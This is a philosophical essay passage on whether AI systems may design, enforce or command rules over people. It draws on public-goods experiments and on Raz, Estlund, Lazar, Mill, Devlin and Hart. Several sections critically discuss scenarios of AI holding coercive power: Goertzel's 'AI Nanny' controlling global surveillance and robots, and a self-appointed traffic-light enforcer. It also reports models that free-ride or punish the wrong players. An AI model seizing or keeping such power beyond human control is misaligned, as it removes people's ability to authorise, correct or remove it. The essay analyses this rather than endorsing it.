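In 2006, Özgür Gürerk and colleagues tested whether people would choose to be subject to punishment. They divided 84 participants into sets of 12. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. In the first round, 37 per cent chose the group with sanctions, and they earned less than those who did not. By the last round, 93 per cent chose it. Its members contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while those in the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

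In 2023, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues reported in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* that they had repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford only 64 per cent had chosen sanctions by the end, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the earnings advantage was too small to rule out chance.

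This is good evidence that many people come to prefer enforcement once they have tried both arrangements. But anyone who disliked sanctions could switch groups in the next round, and the project paid out only to members of the group that funded it, so those who left did not benefit from the contributions of those who stayed. A resident who rejects the city's driving limit would have to move to escape it, and if she ignores it she still breathes the cleaner air. That she benefits without complying helps to explain why the city might want to compel her, but the difficulty of leaving makes it harder to claim that she has chosen to be compelled.

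### Rules designed by an AI

AI systems can also design the penalties. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had four players with unequal sums put coins into a fund that grew by 60 per cent. A referee then divided the fund. The researchers trained one AI referee on simulated players to win as many votes as possible, then let real players try both it and a rival referee and vote on which to use in the final rounds.

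The AI's rule won 66 per cent of votes against equal shares and 61 per cent against shares proportional to the coins each player put in. It won only 54.5 per cent against shares based on the fraction of their own money each player contributed, and under the greatest inequality it had no reliable lead. The AI's rule gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. It also won 63 per cent of votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote.

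Players knew the referees only as "A" and "B", so they voted on results and could not express a view on whether an AI was entitled to decide. Koster and colleagues say that their findings do not support "AI government" and describe their method as a way to design policies that elected people would put into practice.

A later experiment gave an AI more direct power over players. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four players draw on a pool of up to 200 coins. Each round a planner allots them coins, they return as many as they like and keep the rest, and the returned coins grow by 40 per cent. If each player receives 50 coins and returns 36, the pool refills, and everyone can keep 14 coins a round indefinitely. A player who keeps all 50 gains an extra 36 coins that round but leaves the pool a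 quarter smaller.

The researchers compared an AI planner with three fixed rules in 160 groups of four players. When players received equal amounts, only 5 per cent of groups had all four still active after 40 rounds. Allotting coins in proportion to what each player had last returned kept 60 per cent of games going, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing was permanently excluded. The AI, trained to maximise the players' total takings, often stopped giving coins to players, but only briefly. Players took home about two and a half times as much as under the proportional rule, and their takings were more equal. The AI's advantage was smaller in keeping everyone active, with all four players remaining at the end of about 36 per cent of its games, compared with 30 per cent under a rule halfway between equal and proportional.

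The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the AI's behaviour. The rule sustained the pool as well as the AI did, and players liked it better. A city could likewise use an AI to look for good rules and then have the council adopt one that residents can read.

The participants in these experiments had volunteered, and those in the 2022 study could earn at most £8 for about half an hour. Their behaviour is evidence that penalties can raise cooperation and that an AI can devise rules that work, but it doesn't show that anyone may impose such rules on a nurse who never volunteered and needs her car to get to work.

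### When the AI itself punishes

The planner in the 2025 experiment came close to punishing real people, since players it cut off lost income. In other recent experiments, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could punish only simulated players or one another. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models watched one simulated player divide 30 points with another and could then pay to punish unfairness. The models' reported emotions affected their decisions more than the cost did.

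*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models in the public-goods game. Among people, the chance to punish raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but among the models it produced no such gain. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, even tended to punish higher contributors more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gave models the same choice that Gürerk and colleagues gave people, and those trained to reason step by step tended to free-ride. An AI that can design a good penalty in theory may therefore still choose the wrong people to penalise.

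*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which three people played the public-goods game with a computer player labelled either human or AI. The label did not predict how much people cooperated. But the computer player could not punish anyone, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a fine from an AI. They may mind an AI that fines them more than one that only plays alongside them.

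### Communities that police themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom denied that people in these situations need a sovereign. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had looked after shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed over the winter. A local official fined those who sent more and kept half the money. Ostrom found that in lasting arrangements, users usually help to make the rules, and the people who monitor compliance are users themselves or answer to them.

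Sanctions in these communities are also graduated, so a first breach brings a light penalty and repeated breaches bring heavier ones. If the fine for contributing nothing in the public-goods game is 4 tokens the first time and doubles with each repetition, someone who does it four times pays 60 tokens in fines to gain 48. A calculating player would still free-ride twice and then stop, because only the first two fines are smaller than the 12 tokens gained each time. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that agents who look ahead will avoid even lightly punished breaches, because the penalties accumulate. That is true only if an early breach raises the penalties for later ones enough. In a village, concern for the neighbours' opinion may deter people when the fines do not.

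Small sanctions also require many people to impose them. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, an experiment with groups of ten, no single player's punishment was enough to deter a free rider, so members had to coordinate. An AI enforcer would make this coordination unnecessary, but it might also weaken people's habit of imposing sanctions themselves. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes experiments in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm were less willing to punish an unfair human afterwards.

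Ostrom's work weakens the case for the city's AI enforcer, because it shows that people can sometimes prevent free-riding without penalties from above. The council could let the system keep records and leave the sanctions to residents' committees. But such self-government is harder in a city of a million strangers than in Törbel, where the villagers could see whose cows were on the pasture. It is harder still for the climate, because the eight billion people who share the atmosphere have no common assembly and cannot shut anyone out. States can also leave the agreements they join, and Lo Iacono and colleagues cite the temporary American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement as a sign that such arrangements are fragile.

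Ostrom answered that cities, regions and countries can all act without waiting for a world authority, and can build trust by doing so. Such efforts surely help, but a country can still benefit from other countries' emissions cuts without making its own. The argument for compulsion is therefore strongest at the global level, where no electorate exists to vote for an enforcer.

### The whole world as the group

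The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument further in 2019 with his vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated if policing and global governance remain as limited, and people's motives as varied, as they are now. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in ten million wanted to use one, a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would miss eight.

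Penalties would do little here, because someone willing to destroy a city may not care about being fined or even killed. The enforcer would have to make the act impossible. The Next Web (2019) lists extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance among Bostrom's possible remedies. He sketches a system in which everyone wears a recording device, AI screens the recordings, and human officers respond to suspicious behaviour. In a passage quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, he says that the danger gives a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

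*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that societies may be able to influence which technologies appear. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) also doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. The main objection, a version of Locke's, is that a system able to stop 800 people anywhere on Earth could also stop any political opposition, and there would be no outside power to stop those who misused it. Even someone who accepts the hypothesis has to compare the danger of catastrophe with the danger of misuse, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

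In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed a more drastic idea, an "AI Nanny" that would hold back dangerous technologies until humanity understood them better. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would control worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. As safeguards, Goertzel suggested that the system hand over power after a fixed period, perhaps 200 years, and do nothing that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. The second safeguard relies on the system's prediction of what people would think, so it has the same weakness as other attempts to infer agreement without asking for it.

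The main objection to the AI Nanny is that building it safely would require much of the knowledge it is supposed to give people time to acquire. Its makers would have to set goals for a machine more intelligent than themselves, make sure it interpreted them as intended, and be confident that it would give up power two centuries later. Unless they could do all this, they would be giving control of the world to a machine whose behaviour they could not predict, but if they could, they would have much less need of a nanny.

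## Whether superior judgement gives an AI the right to command

Hobbes based the sovereign's right to rule partly on strength, but an older argument, familiar from Plato, bases it on wisdom. The political philosopher David Estlund remarks in *Why Not Epistocracy* that it is natural to think the wise should rule, but that everyone now denies it. For the city, the argument would run as follows.

1. The AI system judges better than the residents do what their shared aims require.
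2. Whoever judges better what people's shared aims require may direct them.
3. Therefore the AI system may direct the residents.

An AI system could be better than people at predicting a policy's effects without being better at deciding what the policy should be. Suppose it can predict how a driving allowance will affect emissions to within 1 per cent, while the council's planners are usually out by 10 per cent. It may still be no better than they are at deciding whether a family of five with one car should get one tonne or 2.5, and no measurement would show which answer is right. Even if it were better at such decisions too, someone would still have to show that better judgement gives it the right to command.

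### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how better judgement could create authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities have their position because they help people do what those people already have reason to do. Placani (2021) sets out the parts of this conception in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

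The central thesis in Raz's account of authority is the normal justification thesis. Under it, an authority normally has a claim on a person's obedience if she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. These include moral reasons, so a driver who cares nothing for the climate may still have a reason to pollute less. Suppose a driver has to decide 100 times whether to take the car. On her own she chooses rightly 60 times, because she doesn't know which trips will add to a traffic jam or how full the buses are. If she follows an AI system's instructions, she chooses rightly 90 times. The system then passes the test for her on these decisions. It might fail for a taxi driver who knows the streets well enough to choose better without it. Raz accepts this result, and thinks a government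 can have authority over some citizens and not others on the same matter.

He also holds that directives should rest mainly on reasons that apply to the people who receive them. If the company that supplies the city's system lowered allowances to earn more commission on fines, it would be acting on its own reasons rather than the drivers'.

Even a better judge has no authority over matters that people should decide for themselves. Under Raz's independence condition, an authority is legitimate only where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding without its help. Placani imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by leaving this to the board, but if the decision were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might fail the condition. Most drivers would likewise lose nothing by letting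 the system choose between two routes to the supermarket. But the system might lack authority over whether a driver crosses the country to see a dying father, even if it could predict which decision the driver would later regret.

A binding directive also replaces the reasons that the authority was supposed to weigh, which Raz calls pre-emption. If the system directs a driver to leave the car at home, she has a reason to do so and also an "exclusionary" reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The system has already weighed her comfort against the traffic, so she should not weigh her comfort again. But a directive excludes only the reasons within its scope. If the system weighed only comfort and traffic, the driver may still act on the fact that her child is ill.

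Pre-emption can be the rational policy, even though it may sound like blind obedience. Suppose that each decision has two options, and that the driver and the system make their mistakes independently. In 100 decisions they will disagree 42 times on average, and the system will be right in 36 of those cases. If the driver always obeys, she chooses rightly 90 times. If she follows her own view in half of the disagreements, and her confidence does not indicate who is right, she chooses rightly only 75 times. She gains by disobeying only where she can recognise a mistake, for example when the system sends her to catch a bus that she can see has broken down.

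Raz's account therefore supports part of the argument from wisdom, but it is not enough to justify enforcement. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that someone might save best for retirement by treating a financial expert's instructions as binding, yet the expert would have no standing to demand obedience. Even if Raz can answer this objection, his conditions concern whether a directive binds the nurse, not whether anyone may fine her for ignoring it or lock her ignition. Placani notes that Raz himself says his two conditions are not always sufficient for legitimacy.

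### How residents could tell

Raz adds that something can be an authority only if its subjects can know that it meets both conditions. If they cannot reliably tell whether it does, they will obey the right authority only by luck.

The council could not satisfy this requirement just by publishing an accuracy figure. Suppose the system is right 95 per cent of the time for nine drivers in ten, but only 45 per cent of the time for the rest, most of whom work nights, so that its average is 90 per cent. If the nurse is in the smaller group and gets 60 per cent of her decisions right on her own, she would do worse by obeying. She could not tell this from the average, and she may not learn it from experience, because she never sees how the trips she gave up would have turned out. Separate figures for night workers would help, if anyone had collected them. The council could also try the system in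 half of the city's districts, but a trial that measured only emissions would not show whether residents had come closer to acting as they had reason to.

Placani's more basic objection relies on a distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to act as if it were true because one thinks there is sufficient reason to. Some philosophers hold that scientists often accept a theory in this way, as a basis for research, without believing it. A driver who knows that she would do better by treating the system's directives as binding has a reason to act as if it were an authority. Placani argues that this gives her no reason to believe that it is one, and Raz's knowability requirement calls for belief.

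Raz could reply that there is nothing further to believe, because on his account whatever meets the conditions is normally an authority. That seems right as a defence of his theory, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts it. It also does not help people who are mistaken about whether a system meets the conditions. Placani points out that a false belief may explain or excuse obedience but does not justify it. If the supplier had inflated the system's accuracy figures, nobody could blame residents for obeying, but the system would never have had authority over them.

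### Why being right does not make anyone boss

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which those are. But he denies that this knowledge gives them authority over everyone else: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

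A defender of rule by the wise could answer with the principle that those with better judgement may rule. Estlund rejects this principle by requiring general acceptability, an idea related to John Rawls's public reason. Under this requirement, nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over others without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept, where "qualified" means roughly "reasonable".

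This blocks the inference even if the expert is right. Suppose the city's AI system is the best judge of driving policy. A justification of its rule would have to include that claim. Some residents might reasonably, though wrongly, doubt it, perhaps because they suspect that the system's data come mostly from people who drive by day. Since they cannot accept the claim, the justification is not acceptable to all qualified points of view, and the system has no authority. More evidence of its accuracy would help only if it left no room for reasonable doubt.

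Estlund defended this view against the economist Bryan Caplan. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he imagined Caplan arguing that economists should get more votes because both men knew that economists were the best judges. Estlund answered that this argument fails if some reasonable citizens could doubt economists' superior judgement. Caplan objected that a majority bosses people about as much as a panel of economists would. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed and said that there can be legitimate bosses.

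He treats majorities differently because rule by experts formally and permanently subjects some people to certain others, and majority rule does not (quoted in Landa and Pevnick 2019). A resident who loses this referendum may win the next. Landa and Pevnick warn against assuming that a defence of direct democracy also covers representative democracy. Councillors do rule over other residents, although voters can remove them.

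Estlund's complaint would still apply to rule by an AI, because it would place some people above others. In practice, some people would choose the AI's data and decide what counts as good judgement, and everyone else would be subject to their choices.

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects that if reasonable doubts are enough to defeat rule by the knowledgeable, as Estlund's requirement implies, they also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Estlund can reply that people have to accept less under democracy, since they need not agree on who is wise. But they still have to accept decisions by majorities they may reasonably think ignorant. Whether Estlund's requirement favours democracy therefore depends heavily on which doubts count as reasonable, and Mulligan thinks the theory needs a better definition of "reasonable".

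Another objection to expert authority does not depend on Estlund's requirement. According to *Authority and Expertise*, the only plausible case for giving experts authority is that obeying them makes up for people's own unreliability. This case fails if deciding to obey raises problems much like those the expert was supposed to solve. Suppose two companies offer the city rival systems, one of which recommends a limit on kilometres and the other a tax on parking. A resident who knows too little to judge between the policies probably can't judge between the systems either. She needs some other evidence, such as a record of successful predictions, before obedience can improve her choices.

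Jason Brennan, who defends giving more political power to the knowledgeable, agrees with Estlund that expertise gives no one authority. He writes on Bleeding Heart Libertarians that his sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but she may not force a diet on him. His own argument is that incompetence can disqualify people from exercising power over others. In the city, this might be a reason to stop residents who know nothing about traffic from setting limits for the nurse. It would not show that an AI system may set them, because disqualifying the residents does not give the system the right to rule.

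### Opaque decisions and the duties of rulers

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) adapts Estlund's argument to machines. By "algocracy" he means government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit what people can do within the system. He does not mean computers that seize power. He concentrates on opacity, people's inability to understand how a system reaches its results, and sets aside worries about the covert use of personal data.

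1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits people's ability to do so.
3. Therefore such reliance threatens the legitimacy of those procedures.

Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. In some of them, software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products sit side by side. This wastes less space and speeds up deliveries. Workers understand the purpose of the arrangement, but they cannot find anything unless the software directs them. Danaher fears that governments may gradually get into the same position by adopting one useful system after another.

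He thinks respect for citizens as moral equals requires that they can examine and question the factors a system uses, though they need not follow every detail. If a system looks for tax evaders, for example, it is not enough on his view for people to know that it picks out those most likely to cheat. Companies and governments often keep these factors secret. Machine-learning systems also develop their own rules from data, and their programmers may be unable to say exactly why they produce a given result. Even someone who understood one program might not understand how it interacts with others.

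Danaher thinks that legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, so an opaque system may still be legitimate overall. Algorithms can find patterns of tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that they can also protect minorities by limiting the discretion of prejudiced officials, though Danaher warns that programmers may build in their own prejudices. If the city's system ended a practice of granting exemptions mainly to the officers' friends, residents would have to weigh the fairer treatment against understanding less about how decisions are made.

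Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies, because opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. A mayor who fines a nurse and refuses to tell her why, for example, wrongs her because he owes her an answer. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers seem not to be bound by such rights and obligations in the relevant sense, so standards of legitimacy for human rulers do not apply to them with quite the same force. He concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need new arguments, not that such rule is legitimate.

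His reply is weakest where people remain in charge. If the council uses the system as its instrument or its delegate, the council still owes the nurse what it owed her before it adopted the system. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates those duties. Suppose an officer signs the system's refusal of the nurse's exemption and cannot find out whether it took her shifts into account. The officer has not considered her case, even if the software processed all the relevant facts.

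A self-appointed enforcer, such as the traffic-light system that holds frequent drivers at red, is a harder case. Perhaps nobody owed the drivers an explanation beforehand, though the system's operators would surely have a duty to stop it once they noticed. But people usually think that the right to rule comes with obligations to the people ruled. If the system cannot have duties to residents, its defenders would have to explain how it could still have that right.

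Some of the harm may also exist even if no one has violated a duty. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* describes the harm of opaque systems as public decisions losing their public character, and notes that privatisation arguably causes the same loss. On this view, residents would have grounds to complain about the traffic lights even if they could not identify anyone at fault.

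### What rulers must explain, and to whom

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, bases duties of explanation on his three questions about power: what it is for, how it is used, and who holds it. Good judgement helps to answer only the first. Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, hold that a right to rule depends entirely on ruling well. Lazar disagrees, and he also denies that ruling well and following proper procedures are together enough to give someone that right.

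He requires power holders to stay within a defined sphere, use no more power than their purpose needs, and apply rules that people know in advance. The public must be able to challenge what they decide and ultimately replace them. He also assumes that power holders get their right to govern from democratic authorisation by the people they govern. If residents authorise the council and can dismiss it, they have power over it in turn.

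Residents cannot do this if the council's power is hidden from them. Lazar therefore adds a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables using a computer that picks them at random, in secret and without a record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. The computer did choose her, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority.

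This resembles Raz's requirement that subjects can recognise an authority. For Raz, though, the nurse must be able to tell whether the system helps her act on the reasons she has, while for Lazar she must be able to tell whether the right people authorised it and whether it keeps to its rules. A very accurate system from an unknown source could meet Raz's requirement and fail Lazar's.

Lazar thinks that rulers owe explanations to the whole community, not only to the person a decision affects, because their authorisation comes from the whole community. A private letter to the nurse would not be enough if other residents could not find out how the system treats night workers. The council would not have to explain every decision unasked, but it would have to be able to explain how the system decides, and to account for particular decisions where the stakes required it.

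Lazar wants these explanations to tell the public which rule a system applies, what evidence it uses, and whether an irrelevant feature such as race would change the result. They need not cover the internal mathematics of a model. Explanations of Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, revealed a mistake that people can understand without any knowledge of computing. The scheme averaged people's incomes over time, so someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year and claimed benefits only in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she had no work.

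He also wants explanations to show whether a decision is robust. Two models might predict traffic equally well, while one grants the nurse an exemption and the other refuses it. If an engineer picked between them arbitrarily, the system's overall accuracy does not answer the nurse's complaint. Finally, he wants a trail showing who made each decision and who authorised them to make it, all the way back to the public. Lazar's example of a broken trail is online copyright, where governments have left enforcement to large platforms, which remove too much material to avoid liability and in effect rewrite the law without permission.

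Critics of demands for explanation say that accuracy matters more, since most patients would choose a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that researchers can test treatments in trials, and that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. Government often lacks these advantages. When a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he will reoffend, nobody can find out what he would have done if released.

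The city's system falls between these cases. The council can measure emissions, so residents might reasonably tolerate an opaque traffic forecast that keeps proving correct. They have more reason to demand an explanation of the nurse's allowance, because no later measurement will show whether it was fair.

Lazar also thinks that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, just because he is a dictator. Arneson's side need not accept this. Since Lazar assumes, and does not try to prove, that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, the two sides still disagree about whether it is wrong for people to be subject to a good ruler they cannot remove.

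### The defence of AI technocracy

The political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra defended government by AI in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020). He assumes that AI systems will become able to form policy better than people, because politics involves complex problems and consequences that nobody fully understands. He considers objections based on people's political nature, the need for participation, the fact that machines are not moral beings, and the value of transparency and accountability. He concludes that none defeats the proposal, as long as people control the direction and fundamental goals of society and there are mechanisms for control and backup. He thinks such a government might, in theory, offer better means of participation.

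Sætra's proposal is more modest than the argument from wisdom, because people would choose the goals and the system would work out how to reach them. This weakens Estlund's objection, because residents could authorise the system without all agreeing that it is the best judge. Some might accept it because it is quick, and others because they can switch it off.

Defenders can also point out that human government is hard to understand, since nobody knows exactly why each councillor voted for a policy. Lazar replies that officials can explain their procedures, evidence and stated reasons without revealing their private motives, and he thinks algorithmic systems could in principle meet the same standard. If he is right, opacity is a reason to reject only some designs for an AI government.

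A more serious difficulty is separating goals from means. Dividing up the remaining emissions seems to be a question of means, but it benefits some people at the expense of others. Residents who control only fundamental goals leave that choice to the system. But if they keep every choice of this kind, the system does little more than forecast and calculate, and it no longer governs in any meaningful sense.

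In 2023 Mark Coeckelbergh and Sætra described a dilemma between technocracy and democracy in climate policy. Letting experts and AI decide might reduce emissions quickly but takes power away from citizens, while democratic politics respects citizens but may be too slow. The city's emissions have fallen by 4 per cent in three years, and at that rate halving them would take more than 37 years. Each year at the present level adds 460,000 tonnes more than a year at the target, and much of the harm falls on people elsewhere who have no vote in the city.

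The dilemma is less severe if the system only advises. It could draw up several plans, the council could publish them with their predicted effects, and councillors could choose between them. The city would then benefit from the system's forecasts without giving it a right to rule. But councillors may reject the best plan because they would lose votes over it, and some residents will then want the system to carry it out anyway. Even if the danger justified this, the system's better judgement would not give it a right to the nurse's obedience.

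## Enforcing shared values on people who reject them

If better judgement does not entitle an AI system to command the nurse, the case for penalising her must depend on the purpose of the penalty. The council could say that her driving harms other people, that she is leaving her neighbours to carry her share of a common burden, or that driving so much is wrong and people in this city do not live that way. Only the last reason would make the penalty value enforcement, which means compelling people to live by moral or social values that they may reject.

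One rule, such as a limit on driving, can rest on all three grounds. A driver might exceed her limit but pay for an equal cut in emissions elsewhere. If the cut is real, her extra driving does the climate no harm, though it still adds to traffic. Someone who cares about fair shares may object that she has bought her way out of a burden that poorer drivers must bear, and someone who thinks frequent driving is selfish will object however much she pays.

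Two other proposals are harder to defend than the driving limit. The first would have the council require every adult to do four hours of unpaid work a month, with an AI system checking who turns up. If residents spend the time filling sandbags beside a river that floods, the rule prevents harm and shares out necessary work, but requiring the same hours to make them more generous upholds a moral view. The second would have the system use microphones on buses to fine passengers 20 euros for rude remarks. A threat that frightens a bus driver out of his job clearly harms him, but a muttered insult harms almost nobody, and fining it mainly upholds a standard of good manners.

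### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Neither a person's own good nor other people's opinion that she ought to act differently is a sufficient reason. Mill meant this to limit public opinion as well as the law. A council that used an AI system to shame the worst drivers by publishing their names would therefore have to show that those drivers were harming others.

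Harm does not always justify compulsion, even on Mill's view. A candidate who gets a job sets back the other applicants, but nobody should stop her. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg added a condition to the principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*. Preventing harm to others is a good reason for a criminal law if the law would work and probably nothing else would work as well without doing more damage to other values. The plan to log every trip may fail this condition. An inspector could enforce a limit of 5,000 kilometres a year by reading each car's odometer once a year, without learning where the nurse had been.

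The principle is harder to apply to harms that no single person causes. The nurse's extra 4,200 kilometres emit 840 kilograms of carbon dioxide, less than a millionth of the city's total, and no one could trace an injury to those emissions. Her critics can answer that the law should look at what 500,000 cars do together. But *Law and morality* (Simmonds, 1998) describes how counting such diffuse effects lets people argue that immoral behaviour which harms nobody today will harm everyone later by causing a general decline in morality. Anyone who counts the nurse's 840 kilograms can't dismiss this argument merely because one rude remark does so little, but they can ask for evidence as good as the evidence about carbon dioxide.

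Mill also thought the law could make people testify in court and do their fair share of the common defence or other joint work that society needs. His view could therefore allow an AI system that checked whether residents turned up for sandbag work, but hardly one that checked whether they had been generous.

### Devlin and Hart

In 1957 a British committee under John Wolfenden recommended, by 12 votes to 1, that sex in private between consenting men should no longer be a crime. Its report said that some private morality and immorality was "not the law's business". The judge Patrick Devlin attacked this principle in a lecture two years later.

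1. Shared ideas about right and wrong hold a society together, and a society that loses them falls apart.
2. A society may use the law to protect whatever is essential to its existence, as it does when it punishes treason.
3. Therefore it may use the law against immorality, even in private.

Under Devlin's test, something was immoral if twelve people picked at random would all agree that it was after discussing it. He did not think that a majority could settle the question. His test is demanding. If 60 per cent of residents hold a view, the chance that twelve of them all hold it before they start talking is about 1 in 460. If 90 per cent hold it, the chance is 28 per cent.

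He also claimed only an initial right to legislate, which other considerations could outweigh. He wanted society to allow as much individual freedom as it could without losing its integrity, and the law to respect privacy as far as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought homosexual sex immoral but concluded that liberty and other factors outweighed the case for punishing it, contrary to the common belief that he wanted to keep it a crime. He held that the law should enforce minimum standards and leave higher ones to teaching, so even he would probably not have supported compulsory generosity.

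Hart argued in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) that legal coercion always needs justifying, because punishment takes away liberty or property and the threat of it restricts even people who never break the law. A society cannot justify coercion just by showing that its moral code approves of it. Some societies have punished people of different races for associating with one another, and most of their members may have approved. Hart distinguished "positive morality", the code that a group actually accepts, from "critical morality", the general principles by which anyone may judge that code. He held that a society must use critical morality to decide whether to enforce its positive morality.

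Hart rejected both of Devlin's premises as stated. He argued that whether a society may preserve itself depends on what kind of society it is and what it must do to survive. It might be better if a society devoted mainly to persecuting a minority disintegrated. He accepted that every society needs some shared morality but denied that it needs exactly the one it has now, since societies usually survive changes in their moral codes. Devlin answered that he had never said every departure from the code was dangerous, just as not every act of sedition is. He meant that immorality can be dangerous, so lawmakers cannot exempt any kind of it in advance. That saves his argument from Hart's charge of absurdity but makes it much less useful to the city council, which would still need evidence that rudeness on buses was causing the city to disintegrate.

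The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* explains that Hart separated this argument about survival from another he found in Devlin, the "conservative thesis". Under this thesis, a majority may defend its moral way of life because it values that way of life, whether or not society would collapse without it. The council would then need no evidence of danger, but a city whose majority loved motoring could use the same argument to penalise people for cycling.

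Lacey (2022) reports in *Patrick Devlin’s The Enforcement of Morals revisited* that criminal-law theorists in the mid-1960s generally thought Hart had won outright, but well over half of the contributors to a journal's 2013 anniversary issue thought Devlin had the stronger argument. They may not have believed his claim about survival, since a philosopher could side with Devlin without it. Gerald Dworkin (1999) accepted Hart's criticism of that claim in an article titled "Devlin Was Right". Modern legal moralists, as philosophers call Devlin's successors, start from the simpler idea that an act's wrongness is a reason to forbid it. Michael Moore applies this to every wrong, even betraying a friend, and relies on liberty, privacy and the drawbacks of enforcement to keep most wrongs out of the criminal courts. Antony Duff restricts the principle itself to public wrongs.

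Neither version would let an AI enforce shared values without limits. Moore would have to weigh the use of microphones against the privacy of every passenger, most of whom are polite. Devlin relied on two limits that the system would remove. He noted that juries sometimes take a very merciful view of the facts when they think a law is too strict, and he treated the haphazard detection of private offences as another reason for restraint.

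### Reasons that all citizens could accept

John Rawls thought that free people will always disagree about religion and about how to live, even when they reason well. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he proposed the liberal principle of legitimacy, which holds that political power is properly used only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse. From this he derived public reason, the requirement to justify political power by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A resident may vote for the driving target both because exhaust fumes damage children's lungs and because she thinks a slow life is the best life, but only the first reason can justify imposing the target on her neighbours, because reasonable people reject the second.

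Rawls applied the requirement to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. He did not think it had to govern all ordinary legislation, in which he included laws against pollution, so it may not apply to the city's driving limit. It would apply to a system that recorded everyone's movements or punished their speech, because that would affect basic liberties.

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) applies Rawls's theory to AI systems that help to run major institutions, such as courts and welfare offices. He argues that citizens must be able to know and accept the principles on which these systems operate, so a company's private goals cannot justify using one. Developers have a duty to test their systems beforehand and explain plainly how they perform. Gabriel also suggests that the basic liberties may now include privacy and protection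 from manipulation. On this account, the council could use an AI system to fine drivers for reasons of health and fairness if it published the rule and explained the system, but it could not fine bus passengers on the ground that politeness is a virtue.

### The perfectionist reply

Perfectionism is the view that the state may promote good lives, even if some citizens reject its judgement of what is good. Joseph Raz defended it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He cared about autonomy, people's ability to shape their own lives, but thought it has value only when they use it to pursue something worthwhile. He concluded that governments should make sure people have good options to choose from. Because punishment and threats invade autonomy, Raz accepted a version of the harm principle, which allows coercion only to prevent harm. In his version, depriving people of options can count as harm.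 He would let a city tax residents to pay for choirs and cycle paths, but would not let it fine people for staying at home.

Raz's theory therefore allows an AI enforcer more aims than Rawls's does, but restricts its means. The system could list the train first in the travel app because walking to the station makes for a better day, or invite residents to volunteer because generosity is good, but it could not penalise anyone for declining. Whether the app may also steer people against their wishes for their own good is a separate question, about paternalism.

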